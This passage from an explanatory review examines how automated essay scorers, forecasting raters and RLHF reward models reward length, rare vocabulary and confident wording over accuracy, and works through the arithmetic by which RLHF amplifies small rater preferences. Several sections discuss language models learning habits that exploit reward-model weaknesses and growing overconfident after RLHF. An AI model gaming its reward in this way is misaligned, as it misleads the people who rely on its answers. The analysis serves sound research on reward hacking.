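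The list also shows the effect of length unusually clearly, because every essay was equally meaningless. All four essays that scored 4 had fewer than 540 words, and every essay that scored 6 had at least 896. The team made longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. One essay, at 1,071 words, exceeded the engine's limit and scored 0.

These were practice scores. On the real GRE, a human reader also graded every essay, and ETS brought in a second reader when the first disagreed with e-rater. BABEL essays would have failed there only because a person would have read them.

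### The detector and Perelman's answer

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) replied for ETS in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five writing tasks and confirmed the problem. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or 5. The 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammar, lowered many scores to 3 on three of the tasks but hardly changed scores on the other two.

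They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell BABEL essays from real ones using the measurements e-rater already made. It sorted all 41,260 essays in the test set correctly. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged only 90, and human readers had given all but one of those a score of 1 or lower. (The paper's abstract gives the number flagged as 76, which is the figure for one of the five tasks.)

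The detector's success helps explain why the scorer failed. The BABEL essays and the real ones did not overlap at all on e-rater's measure of sophisticated vocabulary, so e-rater's own measurements already showed clearly that the BABEL essays were abnormal. But e-rater calculated scores as a weighted sum, which kept adding credit as the words became rarer, even at levels no student had ever reached. ETS had fitted the weights to normal essays, which could not have shown that the link between rare words and good writing would break down outside the normal range.

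Perelman replied that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", since no student could run BABEL in an exam room. He was concerned about the milder strategy of padding essays and memorising impressive words. A detector trained on pure gibberish would almost certainly miss those essays. He also pointed out that the newer e-rater still gave a 5 to about three-quarters of the BABEL essays written for a teacher-training test, and to nearly all of those for one of the English proficiency tasks.

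Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to write like BABEL, but doubt that essays containing only a little nonsense would fool an engine as successfully. They cite an earlier ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% is a small change, only ten words in a 200-word essay. The experiment suggests that fancy vocabulary on its own does little to raise a student's score, but it did not test vocabulary and padding together.

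### Inserting false statements

Singla, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Calling Out Bluff*, tested partly nonsensical essays more systematically. They took school essays from a public dataset covering eight questions, altered up to 25% of each essay, and compared the scores before and after. They used EASE and four newer scorers based on neural networks, which learn features from data instead of relying only on features people specify.

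Some alterations inserted song lyrics, political speeches, Wikipedia sentences, true facts or obviously false statements. Others deleted sentences, shuffled them or damaged the grammar. One altered essay, about a cyclist's journey through the heat, included the claims that "Water is made of chlorine" and that green tea comes from cocoa beans.

On four of the eight questions, EASE and a scorer called Memory-Nets gave higher scores to around half the essays after the researchers inserted falsehoods. Another scorer, LSTM-MoT, lowered its scores on all eight questions. For the size of the changes, Singla and colleagues report averages across all eight kinds of added text, and across three kinds of deletion. The table gives them as percentages of the score range, separately for essays whose scores rose and essays whose scores fell:

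| Scorer | Rise after additions | Fall after additions | Rise after deletions | Fall after deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | 12.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| SkipFlow | 8.7 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| BERT-based | 14.5 | 23.5 | 14.4 | 23.8 |
| Memory-Nets | about 30 | about 20 | 30 | 21 |
| LSTM-MoT | 6.1 | 27.0 | 5.9 | 26.4 |

LSTM-MoT, which Singla and colleagues rank first of the five models at catching bad material, was probably reacting to disruption in general and not checking facts. It lowered its scores about as often, and by about as much, when sentences were removed as when outside sentences were added. The researchers suspect that false statements sometimes lower scores because their word combinations are unusual.

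People reacted more strongly, lowering their scores by roughly 3 to 4 points out of 10 across the altered essays, while the scorers' average changes ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 2. The neural scorers had not solved the BABEL problem either. On a question graded from 1 to 6, the five scorers gave one BABEL essay 2, 4, 2, 4 and 5.

The inserted falsehoods were also irrelevant, which weakens this test as a measure of grounding. A person could mark down the cyclist essay for wandering off the subject without knowing anything about water. Changing 20 strike ballots to 35 leaves a justification just as relevant and fluent, so the human readers' advantage might shrink or vanish on such an error.

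### Language models as essay scorers

Large language models can follow a written question and a rubric, and recent studies suggest that they have different weaknesses from the older engines.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested several of the old tricks on a scorer that uses GPT-5 models to check a response for specified features. A conventional formula then converts those features into a score from 1 to 5. They altered 545 short responses to a situational judgment test, in which students explain how they would handle problems such as a quarrel between two project leaders. The unaltered responses averaged 3.11.

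Pasting in a second copy of the response lowered the average to 2.82. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an earlier study, in which the same change raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale when the scorer was built on an older kind of language model. Adding a summary of the scenario made responses 77% longer but left the average almost unchanged, at 3.12. Random spelling errors made little difference until they affected about a third of all characters, when a person could barely read the text.

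The researchers had a language model rewrite the responses at different reading levels to vary vocabulary and sentence structure while keeping the meaning. In one example, a response with words like "acknowledging" and "efficiency" scored 4.6, and so did a version in very short, simple sentences. Across all the responses, the average score rose slightly, from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex. Some of this difference may reflect lost content, since the simplest versions were also the shortest.

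These results count against assuming that a language model will reward long words and padding as e-rater does. However, they come from one scorer, tested by employees of the company that administers the test. The company had designed the scorer to ignore writing quality and assess behaviour such as collaboration. Adding a stock sentence that promised to act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" did raise the average slightly, to 3.28. The sentence claims the kind of behaviour the test was meant to measure, and the scorer could not verify whether the student would behave that way. The study did not test factual accuracy, because the responses concerned imaginary situations.

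Length also seems to matter less to language models than to people in ordinary essay grading. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), essay length correlated with human scores at 0.73 and with the language models' scores at 0.24 to 0.51, with a median of 0.42. The models agreed best with people on the questions where human scores depended least on length. The long essays may have developed their arguments more fully in ways that the models undervalued, so it is unclear whether people or models scored them more accurately.

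These models were not trained on the human grades. A scorer fitted to those grades could improve its predictions by learning the human preference for length. The result may therefore not hold for the reward models in RLHF. It also may not hold for models that judge chatbot answers, which earlier research found to be biased towards long responses.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, measured how closely five openly available models agreed with human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The best model reached 0.60 when giving essays a single overall score, but only 0.32 when scoring six separate traits. The models also tended to grade grammar and conventions more harshly than people did. These models were several generations old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

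### Where the comparison with training breaks down

The SAT results are weak evidence that readers fail to notice errors. The College Board wanted to measure writing, so a reader who disregarded a wrong date was following the rules. The crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive chatbot responses are better evidence, because they had been instructed to look for factual mistakes. A justification is meant to inform someone, so a grader who overlooks a false figure in one has missed part of its purpose.

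Training also tests a scorer's weaknesses far more heavily than students do. A student sits an exam a few times and has to guess what the engine rewards. A language model in RLHF receives scores for huge numbers of responses, so it can pick up a habit that scores well even if no person has identified it. Developers can refit the reward model when they notice such a habit, much as ETS updated e-rater, but the dispute over BABEL suggests that fixing a known exploit may leave subtler versions in place.

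Essay tests can score some kinds of accuracy, as a later version of the SAT essay did. The College Board discontinued this version for most students in 2021, according to PrepScholar's *SAT Essay Scoring*. Students analysed a text supplied with the question, and readers gave separate scores for reading, analysis and writing. The top reading score required a response free of "errors of fact or interpretation" about the text, according to the Illinois State Board of Education's *SAT Essay webinar Nov 2019*. Readers could enforce this because they had the text in front of them.

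## Forecasting rationales checked against outcomes

Readers of the later SAT essay could check it against a source text, while a forecaster's readers have to wait for the outcome, which no rater can influence. With enough rationales and outcomes, researchers can test whether the rationales that readers like come with more accurate probabilities.

Forecasting rationales can be checked against outcomes, which is true of few other kinds of justification. Nobody may ever establish whether a memo in favour of a merger was right, and on an exam question, a grader who knows the answer can mark the answer and ignore the reasoning. A forecast with a careless rationale can still turn out right by luck, so the method needs thousands of cases.

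### Sixty patterns and two measures of accuracy

Karvetski and colleagues published the main study of this kind in June 2026. It uses data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Participants left 424,764 rationales, but many were not useful for this purpose. For example, the stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept each forecaster's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions. Half of these had 35 words or fewer.

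The sixty patterns that GPT-4o scored came from research on judgment and from the tournament's own training materials. The researchers listed the patterns in advance and predicted for most of them whether they would be associated with better or worse forecasts. Ten patterns appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, so the analysis used the other fifty.

The researchers measured the accuracy of each forecast by subtracting its Brier score from the local crowd's, using the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the same question as the local crowd. Suppose the crowd puts the chance of the Ellery strike at 20% and a forecaster says 10%. If there is no strike, the crowd scores 0.04 and the forecaster 0.01, a difference of +0.03. If there is a strike, the scores are 0.64 and 0.81, a difference of −0.17. Comparing forecasters with the crowd keeps them from looking skilled just because they picked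 easy questions.

The other measure covers a forecaster's whole season. For each day a question was open, the researchers took the Brier score of the person's latest forecast. They averaged these daily scores, compared the average with other people's on the same question, and averaged the comparisons over all the questions the person had answered. Unlike the measure for single forecasts, this one rewards people who update as news comes in. It covers 1,770 seasonal records, each with at least ten questions.

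Finally, the researchers combined the fifty patterns into one "pattern score" per rationale with LASSO, a form of regression that drops predictors that add little. They fitted it on part of the data and tested it on the rest. The score is the accuracy expected from the patterns alone.

### Which rationales went with poor forecasts

The pattern score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. For older methods of text analysis, which mostly count words from fixed lists, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39.

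A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, but luck limits how high any such figure can be. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 10% gets a very poor score, 0.81, the one time in ten that the event happens. In a comparison across seasons, the pattern score predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the forecaster's record from the previous season did (0.16 against 0.13). Luck partly cancels out over a whole season, and the past record predicted season-long accuracy clearly better than the pattern score did (0.70 against 0.55).

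A reader could use the pattern score to discard weak forecasts, but not to pick the best one. When the researchers sorted the rationales into nine equal groups by pattern score, forecasts in the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average, and those in the third-lowest by 0.04. Accuracy hardly changed within the middle and top thirds.

Extreme Confidence had the largest negative weight in the model for single forecasts, at −0.019. This was about twice the weight of Confirmation Bias, which covers rationales that give evidence for a favoured outcome without looking for evidence against it. The largest positive weight, 0.023, was for rationales whose wording matched the stated probability.

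This result is hard to interpret because a separate pattern, Inevitable or Impossible, describes very similar language but had a positive weight of 0.011. When a regression gives opposite weights to overlapping predictors, neither weight means much on its own. The researchers had made no prediction for this pattern because calling something impossible can be an overstatement, but it can also be correct, as when a deadline is a day away. GPT-4o may have distinguished the two cases to some extent.

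GPT-4o's input included the probability as well as the text. A forecast of 1% or 99% could have raised its confidence rating, and extreme probabilities score worst when they are wrong. The link between high confidence ratings and poor forecasts may therefore come partly from the probability rather than the wording.

Extreme Confidence dropped out of the model for forecasters, so a very confident rationale seems to be a warning about that forecast more than about the person who wrote it. Simplification Bias, which means reducing a complicated situation to a simplistic one, had the largest negative weight in that model.

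### What the raters rewarded

In the tournament's last season, the organisers showed some rationales as tips to forecasters on a parallel platform who had already made their own forecasts on the same questions. These forecasters saw the text but not the probability, and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 ratings of the 5,190 rationales that met their filters and had at least three ratings. These rationales averaged 133 words, compared with 60 in the main sample.

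The average rating correlated at only 0.07 with forecast accuracy. The pattern score, fitted to earlier seasons, reached 0.23 on the same rationales. The lowest-rated forecasts were somewhat less accurate than the rest, but among the top two-thirds by rating, higher-rated forecasts were not detectably more accurate.

Ratings were much more informative when averaged over many rationales from the same forecaster. For the 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, the average rating had a correlation of 0.40 with accuracy over the season. The pattern score's correlation was 0.50, which was not clearly better. Readers apparently learn a fair amount about a person's skill from many rationales, even though they learn very little about a single forecast from its rationale.

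The ratings themselves were easy to predict. Their correlation with length was 0.62 (the researchers used the square root of the word count, which reduces the influence of very long texts). With the Fact Based pattern it was 0.64. To see how much each feature mattered with the others held constant, the researchers ran the same regression twice, once to predict ratings and once to predict accuracy:

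| Feature of the rationale | Weight in predicting ratings | Weight in predicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Largest of all, positive | Small, negative |
| Fact Based | Fairly large, positive | Little |
| Extreme Confidence | Near zero | Largest of all, negative |

Rationales that scored high on Fact Based tended to come with better forecasts, so raters were right to favor them. But most of that advantage overlapped with other patterns, and the label added little once those were known, so raters gave it too much weight. They also gave a lot of weight to length, which was not useful for judging the forecast.

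Raters did penalise vagueness. They gave lower ratings to rationales that fit GPT-4o's pattern for "fact-deficient, obfuscating generalities", such as broad claims about what a government wants. They also marked down rationales that relied on gut feeling or oversimplified. The forecasts in all these cases were worse too. When the patterns were considered one at a time, raters tended to like those associated with accuracy and dislike the others, with a correlation of 0.45 between a pattern's links to ratings and to accuracy. But raters misjudged how much each pattern should count relative to the others, and the regression weights for ratings and accuracy had a correlation of 0.06.

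This supports the narrow claim that readers fail to penalise overconfidence, but contradicts the simple claim that they prefer opinion to facts. Raters like these would probably mark down the assured Ellery justification for its generalities about leverage and reputational costs, but the word "undoubtedly" would barely lower its rating. If the writer kept that word and replaced the generalities with three paragraphs of port history, the rating should rise a good deal, whether or not the forecast improved.

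### Whether the comparison is fair

The gap between 0.07 and 0.23 overstates how badly people read rationales, because GPT-4o was given the probability and the raters were not. The raters therefore could not have judged whether the text agreed with the probability, which was the pattern with the largest positive weight. None of the study's checks on the prompt's wording withheld the probability from GPT-4o, so it is hard to know how much of the gap would remain without it.

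Another difference is that the researchers fitted the pattern score to predict accuracy, whereas the organisers asked raters about usefulness and gave them CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist from the tournament's training. Its advice to forecasters included using comparison classes (groups of similar past events), looking for the right information, applying statistical models and considering other perspectives. Raters who rewarded facts were therefore partly following instructions. One reason raters ignored overconfidence may be that the checklist has no item specifically about it.

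Raters disagreed with one another a lot. Among pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average correlation was 0.33. When the researchers reduced the scale to high and low ratings, pairs agreed 69% of the time. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 82% of pattern scores when the only options were present and absent.

Noise alone can't explain the 0.07, however. The patterns and length together predicted the average ratings with a correlation of 0.74, which would be impossible if the averages were mostly noise. Even if the averages were as noisy as that figure allows, removing the noise would only raise 0.07 to about 0.09. The raters did share preferences, but for single forecasts those preferences had little to do with accuracy.

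GPT-4o's scores also depended on how the researchers asked for them. They normally had it score all sixty patterns at once, but when they asked about one pattern at a time, on a sample of 500 rationales, only 60% of the scores stayed the same. For the pattern that flags a mismatch between rationale and probability, GPT-4o gave the top mark to 497 of the 500, although in the normal setup it had found that the two matched in nearly every rationale. Asking a model about a single fault on its own evidently makes it more likely to report that fault.

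### A second set of forecasts

GPT-4o's training data could have included the outcomes of the tournament questions, since the events were in the news years before the model was trained. Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the pattern score, without refitting it, to a separate experiment whose 24 questions were not resolved until summer 2025, after the training data ended in October 2023.

Participants in this experiment forecast quantities, such as a price or a count, by giving a middle estimate and a range meant to contain the true figure half the time. Other participants then rated each forecaster's rationale by how much it helped them update their own forecasts. After filtering, 42,809 rationales remained.

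| | Human ratings | Pattern score |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts, tournament | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Single forecasts, 2025 experiment | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Forecasters, tournament | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Forecasters, 2025 experiment | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The pattern score still performed well, so memory of the outcomes probably explains little of its earlier success. Surprisingly, the ratings slightly outperformed it on single forecasts. They also separated better forecasts from worse ones in the upper part of the range, which they had failed to do in the tournament.

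The two settings differed in nearly every way, including the questions, the people and the instructions, so the cause is uncertain. Asking people what would help them update their own forecasts may bring them closer to thinking about accuracy than asking them how well a text follows a checklist. If so, how AI developers word their questions to raters could matter quite a lot.

These raters had similar preferences, though. Length again correlated most strongly with ratings (0.53), followed by Fact Based (0.43), so the preferences cannot be just a product of the tournament's checklist. It is still unclear whether the indifference to overconfidence is equally general.

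### Hedging and comparison classes in earlier studies

Two earlier studies looked for signs of skill in the text itself. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, used data from Good Judgment Open, a public website where anyone can post forecasts. They compared the justifications that the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate forecasters wrote for yes-or-no questions.

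The best forecasters wrote more, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks per justification, compared with 47 for the other group. They used more numbers, and they quoted outside sources, referred to the past and expressed uncertainty more often. In a model trained to tell the groups apart, phrases like "it seems unlikely" predicted the best forecasters, while phrases like "it will be" and "there will be" predicted the other group.

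In the same paper, Zong and colleagues also examined financial analysts' notes on company earnings, comparing each analyst's accurate forecasts with the same analyst's inaccurate ones. The accurate forecasts had less uncertain wording, which is at odds with the previous result that seemed to support hedging.

The two results are compatible. Skilled forecasters may hedge more than others overall because they appreciate how much can go wrong, while any one person is more often right when feeling sure. Zong and colleagues suggest this explanation and found weak support for it. Analysts who used more uncertain wording had somewhat smaller errors on average (a correlation of −0.24), but there were only 19 analysts. A model trained to hedge everything would resemble a skilled forecaster on average, but readers couldn't tell from its wording which answers to trust.

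The 2026 study fits this reading. Extreme Confidence had a negative weight for single forecasts, and so did Speculative Terms, a pattern for guesses about what "could" or "might" happen. Whether firm or tentative wording is a good sign depends on the evidence.

Similarly, forecasters in the 2026 study who wrote more were a little more accurate over a season (0.24), but the length of a rationale had practically no correlation with the accuracy of that forecast. Raters who reward length may be noticing a real sign of a diligent forecaster and wrongly using it to judge individual rationales.

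Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues tested two more specific ideas in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. One was that good forecasters use comparison classes. When a 2019 tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile that summer, one participant wrote that Kim goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The second rationale is drier, but a reader could work out a rough probability from it.

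The other idea concerned two kinds of complexity, both of which sound analytical. Dialectical complexity means weighing conflicting considerations, with words like "however". Elaborative complexity means adding considerations that agree, with words like "moreover", and it tends to go with a firm stand.

Among 485 paid participants in the 2019 tournament, accuracy had a correlation of 0.20 with dialectical complexity (weighing opposing views) and 0.18 with the use of comparison classes, but only 0.12 with length and 0.11 with elaborative complexity (adding reasons for one's own side). In data from the 2011–2015 tournament, which overlap with those of the 2026 study, the correlations were 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity, both again higher than for length. Analytic style is therefore too broad a category to call good or bad, because its components differ in how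 strongly they correlate with accuracy.

Forecasters' reports about their own reasoning were less closely correlated with accuracy than an automatic measure based on what they wrote. In the tournament's last year, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. Ticking the box had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the automatic measure.

### Better rationales without better forecasts

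These figures are all correlations, so they don't show that writing a rationale in a certain way makes the forecast better. A developer would need to know whether it does before using such patterns as a training reward. Two experiments within the tournament offer some evidence on this, and it is not encouraging.

The tournament randomly assigned some participants to a short course on probability, which covered comparison classes and common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who took the course with 199 who did not. The trained group wrote longer rationales and scored higher on Statistical Reasoning, Fact Based and three other patterns, even after an adjustment for length. Their forecasts were no more accurate, with average seasonal scores of −0.12 against −0.13. The sample was fairly small, and an earlier analysis by Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, which covered more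 of the tournament's participants, did find a modest benefit from training. Even so, people can evidently learn to write rationales that look well reasoned faster than they learn to forecast accurately.

The other experiment comes closer to what happens in AI training. In the tournament's last year, organisers told some participants that they would judge them on how well their rationales followed the CHAMPS KNOW checklist, and not on accuracy. The earlier study by Karvetski and colleagues gives the results. The figures below are for participants who had all taken the training, with accuracy in standard deviations above or below the average forecaster:

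| Group | Average words per rationale | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, not judged on rationales | 45.9 | 0.01 |
| Individuals, judged on rationales | 61.9 | 0.00 |
| Teams, not judged on rationales | 53.6 | 0.21 |
| Teams, judged on rationales | 73.2 | 0.18 |

Participants wrote over a third more when their rationales were going to be graded, but their forecasts were no better. In a regression over all four years, judging participants on their rationales had a slight positive effect on accuracy (0.04), less than half the effect of training. The organisers judged some participants on both rationales and accuracy, and these participants did a little better than the groups in the table.

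Grading people by the checklist mostly made them write more, even though experts had refined it over four seasons and its advice accurately describes what good forecasters do.

### Grades for the reasoning of AI forecasters

Some benchmarks grade language models' forecasting rationales as well as their forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called Prophet Arena, which uses upcoming events from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on real outcomes. Every model receives the same news summaries and current market prices, and returns a probability with a short rationale. Only the probabilities count towards the ranking. The results cover 1,367 events that had finished by October 2025, three-quarters of them in sport.

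In a separate analysis of 100 events, a model judge graded the rationales from 1 to 5 on five criteria: choosing sources, extracting evidence, combining that evidence into an argument, matching the probability to the argument, and recognizing uncertainty. The table compares the average grades with two measures of the forecasts, both of which are better when lower. One of them, calibration error, is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

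| Model | Reasoning grade | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 | 0.060 |

The grades and the Brier scores agreed on the best and worst models, but Gemini had the second-best grade and the second-worst Brier score. With so few models, this agreement is weak evidence, since about 12% of random orderings would match the Brier ranking at least as well. The Brier scores of the middle three models are also so close that their true order is uncertain.

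The criterion for recognising uncertainty is the most interesting one, because calibration measures something similar by checking probabilities against outcomes. Gemini and Claude got almost identical grades for it, 3.74 and 3.75, but Gemini had the worst calibration of the five models and Claude the best. A rationale can therefore discuss what might go wrong well even when the probability given with it is inaccurate.

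Yang and colleagues take a more favourable view. They note that GPT-5's lead over the other models was largest in synthesis and in the fit between argument and probability, and they conclude that higher-order reasoning is what limits forecasting once a model can handle evidence. The synthesis grades do match the Brier ranking more closely than the overall grades do, with only Gemini and Claude in the wrong order. The explanation is plausible, but five models are too few to establish it.

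To check the judge, people graded 170 of the forecasts with the same instructions, and their marks differed from the judge's by less than half a point on average. This suggests that the judge applied its criteria much as a person would. The comparison doesn't test whether the criteria identify accurate forecasts, and the tournament raters show that people's own grades may not identify them.

Models that saw only market prices forecast almost as well as models that also saw news. A model can therefore earn a good Brier score by staying close to the market price, whatever its rationale argues. When it does, the strength of its argument may have little to do with the accuracy of its probability, and a judge who reads the argument is mainly assessing the writing.

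### Plausible science and poor predictions

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a benchmark that tests how well models forecast scientific results. Wu, Lu and colleagues built it from 4,760 advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. They tested six models on advances published after each model's training data ended.

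On yes-or-no questions about whether a result would appear by a certain date, the models were right between 45% and 53% of the time. Random guessing would have given 50%, and always answering "no" would have given 57%. The models were also overconfident on these questions. They did far better when they chose which of four technical approaches would succeed. GPT-5.4 picked the right one 79% of the time.

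In one example, GPT-5.4 used the language of good forecasting. The question was whether researchers would show, by December 2025, that certain compounds strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 said no because "the base rate for this exact finding" was fairly low, but it gave no figure or set of past cases. Researchers did report the result, so the forecast was wrong. Asked about an altered version in which the compounds did not strengthen the pain relief, GPT-5.4 said yes, citing the amount of research under way, and was wrong again. Mentioning a base rate without an actual count of past cases, like the 2 ballots in 20 at Ellery, adds analytic style but no factual grounding.

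CUSP also asks models to propose a method for solving a scientific problem. A language model grades each proposal from 0 to 10, with separate scores for feasibility (whether the method could work) and alignment (whether it matches what scientists actually did). The separate scores make this a good test of whether plausibility tracks reality, although the proposals are not rationales for a probability. Across the six models, feasibility averaged between 4.8 and 6.0, while the best score for alignment was 3.3.

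Progress between models was uneven in the same way. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the specificity grade rose from 2.9 to 6.2 and the novelty grade from 2.4 to 4.9, but the alignment grade rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions went from 52% to 49%, which is no real change. Someone who read only the proposals would have seen a large improvement and might have expected better forecasts too.

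A proposal with low alignment may still be good, since a problem can have several solutions and scientists publish only the ones they tried. The overall grade was somewhat informative, since GPT-5.4 had the highest grade and was also the best at choosing between approaches. But the grade did not track whether an advance would happen at all.

It was possible to do better on these questions. Wu and colleagues gave people the same evidence that GPT-4o had received on 100 advances in AI, and they answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. The people took part after many of the results had come out, and although they were told to skip anything they recognised, some may have partly remembered the answers. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about newer models.

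## How reward models learn and amplify rater preferences

The forecasting raters shared a preference for long rationales, although length did not indicate whether an individual forecast was accurate. In RLHF, a preference that barely shows in the raters' choices can become something the trained model does nearly every time, partly for arithmetic reasons.

### From choices to scores

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links comparisons to scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard version. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater chooses A is

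$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. With a gap of 0, raters split evenly. With a gap of 1, they choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95% of the time.

We can also calculate the gap from a preference rate, since it is the natural logarithm of the odds. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a 54.4% preference for jargon, which gives odds of 0.544/0.456, or about 1.19, and a gap of about 0.18. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would score a response 0.18 higher for containing jargon.

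### From scores to outputs

Developers then train the language model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for drift. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different responses have moved from their starting values. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

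This problem has an exact solution. For each response y to a given prompt,

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{old}}(y)\; e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For two responses whose rewards differ by 0.18, the odds between them change by a factor of exp(0.18/β). At β = 0.05 this is about 34. If the model used jargon in half its responses before training, the odds go from 1 to 1 to 34 to 1, which means jargon in 97% of responses.

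The result depends heavily on β and on how common the jargon was at the start:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Jargon after training, from 50% | Jargon after training, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 54% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 59% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 85% | 24% |
| 0.05 | 34 | 97% | 64% |

At β = 1, a model that starts at 50% ends up using jargon exactly as often as the raters chose it. At lower values, it uses jargon more often than they did, even though the reward model in this example has no errors, because maximising reward amplifies the raters' slight preference.

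The calculation generously assumes that jargon is worth 0.18 on every prompt, independent of everything else in the response, and that training reaches the optimum, which real training may not do. The 54.4% is also uncertain because it comes from only some of the 2,500 sampled pairs. If the true figure were 52%, the same β would raise the share of responses containing jargon from 50% to 83%.

The same arithmetic amplifies good preferences, usually by more. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 80% of the time. The gap is then 1.39, almost eight times the gap for jargon, so a model trained on these scores would choose a plain correct answer over a jargon-filled wrong one whenever it could produce both. Small stylistic preferences determine what the model learns where nothing in the reward opposes them, including when raters cannot tell right from wrong, like the crowdworkers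 who missed errors in assertive text. If raters never look at the records, the gap between the true count of 20 strike ballots at Ellery and the false count of 35 will be about zero, and wording will determine which version the model learns to write.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its objective has the same optimum as training against a reward model, so it amplifies rater preferences too.

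### Hedges and a reward model from 2023

Real reward models also make mistakes. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first tests of how a reward model treats hedges. They used a small open model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" The replies used 30 common phrasings, some plain, some with strengtheners and some with hedges like "I think it's". The mean score was 4.03 for plain replies, 0.82 for those with strengtheners and −1.86 for those with hedges.

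Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap between plain statements and hedges would mean that raters choose the plain version 99.7% of the time, but the data showed no preference that strong. Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones across the four preference datasets used to train the reward model. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

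Strengtheners such as "undoubtedly" had no advantage either. They appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. The annotators disliked hedges, but they also slightly preferred plain text to text with strengtheners.

The steep scores are not directly comparable with this slight aversion, so they may not show that it was amplified. In a reply about a capital city, the hedge makes up most of the text, while in the datasets it might be one phrase in several paragraphs.

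A preference for plain statements can still raise expressed confidence, because readers treat plain statements much like confident ones. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI system's answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. Participants relied on nearly 90% of the answers with plain openings, about the same as for openings that expressed certainty, and looked up about 90% of the answers that opened with hedges.

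The researchers found that GPT-3 and Llama 2 models, when asked to indicate their certainty, used more hedges than strengtheners before RLHF and more strengtheners than hedges after it. The scores may also help explain this change, since a model that has to indicate its certainty loses less reward with a strengthener than with a hedge.

### Confidence scores on identical answers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied stated confidence without changing the answer. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better, and added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10. Then they appended a line such as "Confidence: 9", choosing the number at random from either 7 to 10 or 0 to 3.

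When the two responses differed only in this number, the reward models consistently favoured the one with the high number, whether the responses were good or bad. When the researchers put the low number on the better response and the high number on the worse one, the models picked the worse response much more often than they had without any numbers.

This is a very clean test of confidence because every word of the answer stays the same, but it is also artificial. Preference datasets seldom contain confidence scores, so the reward models probably did not learn from raters to favor a score of 9. The preference may have carried over from confidence expressed in ordinary wording.

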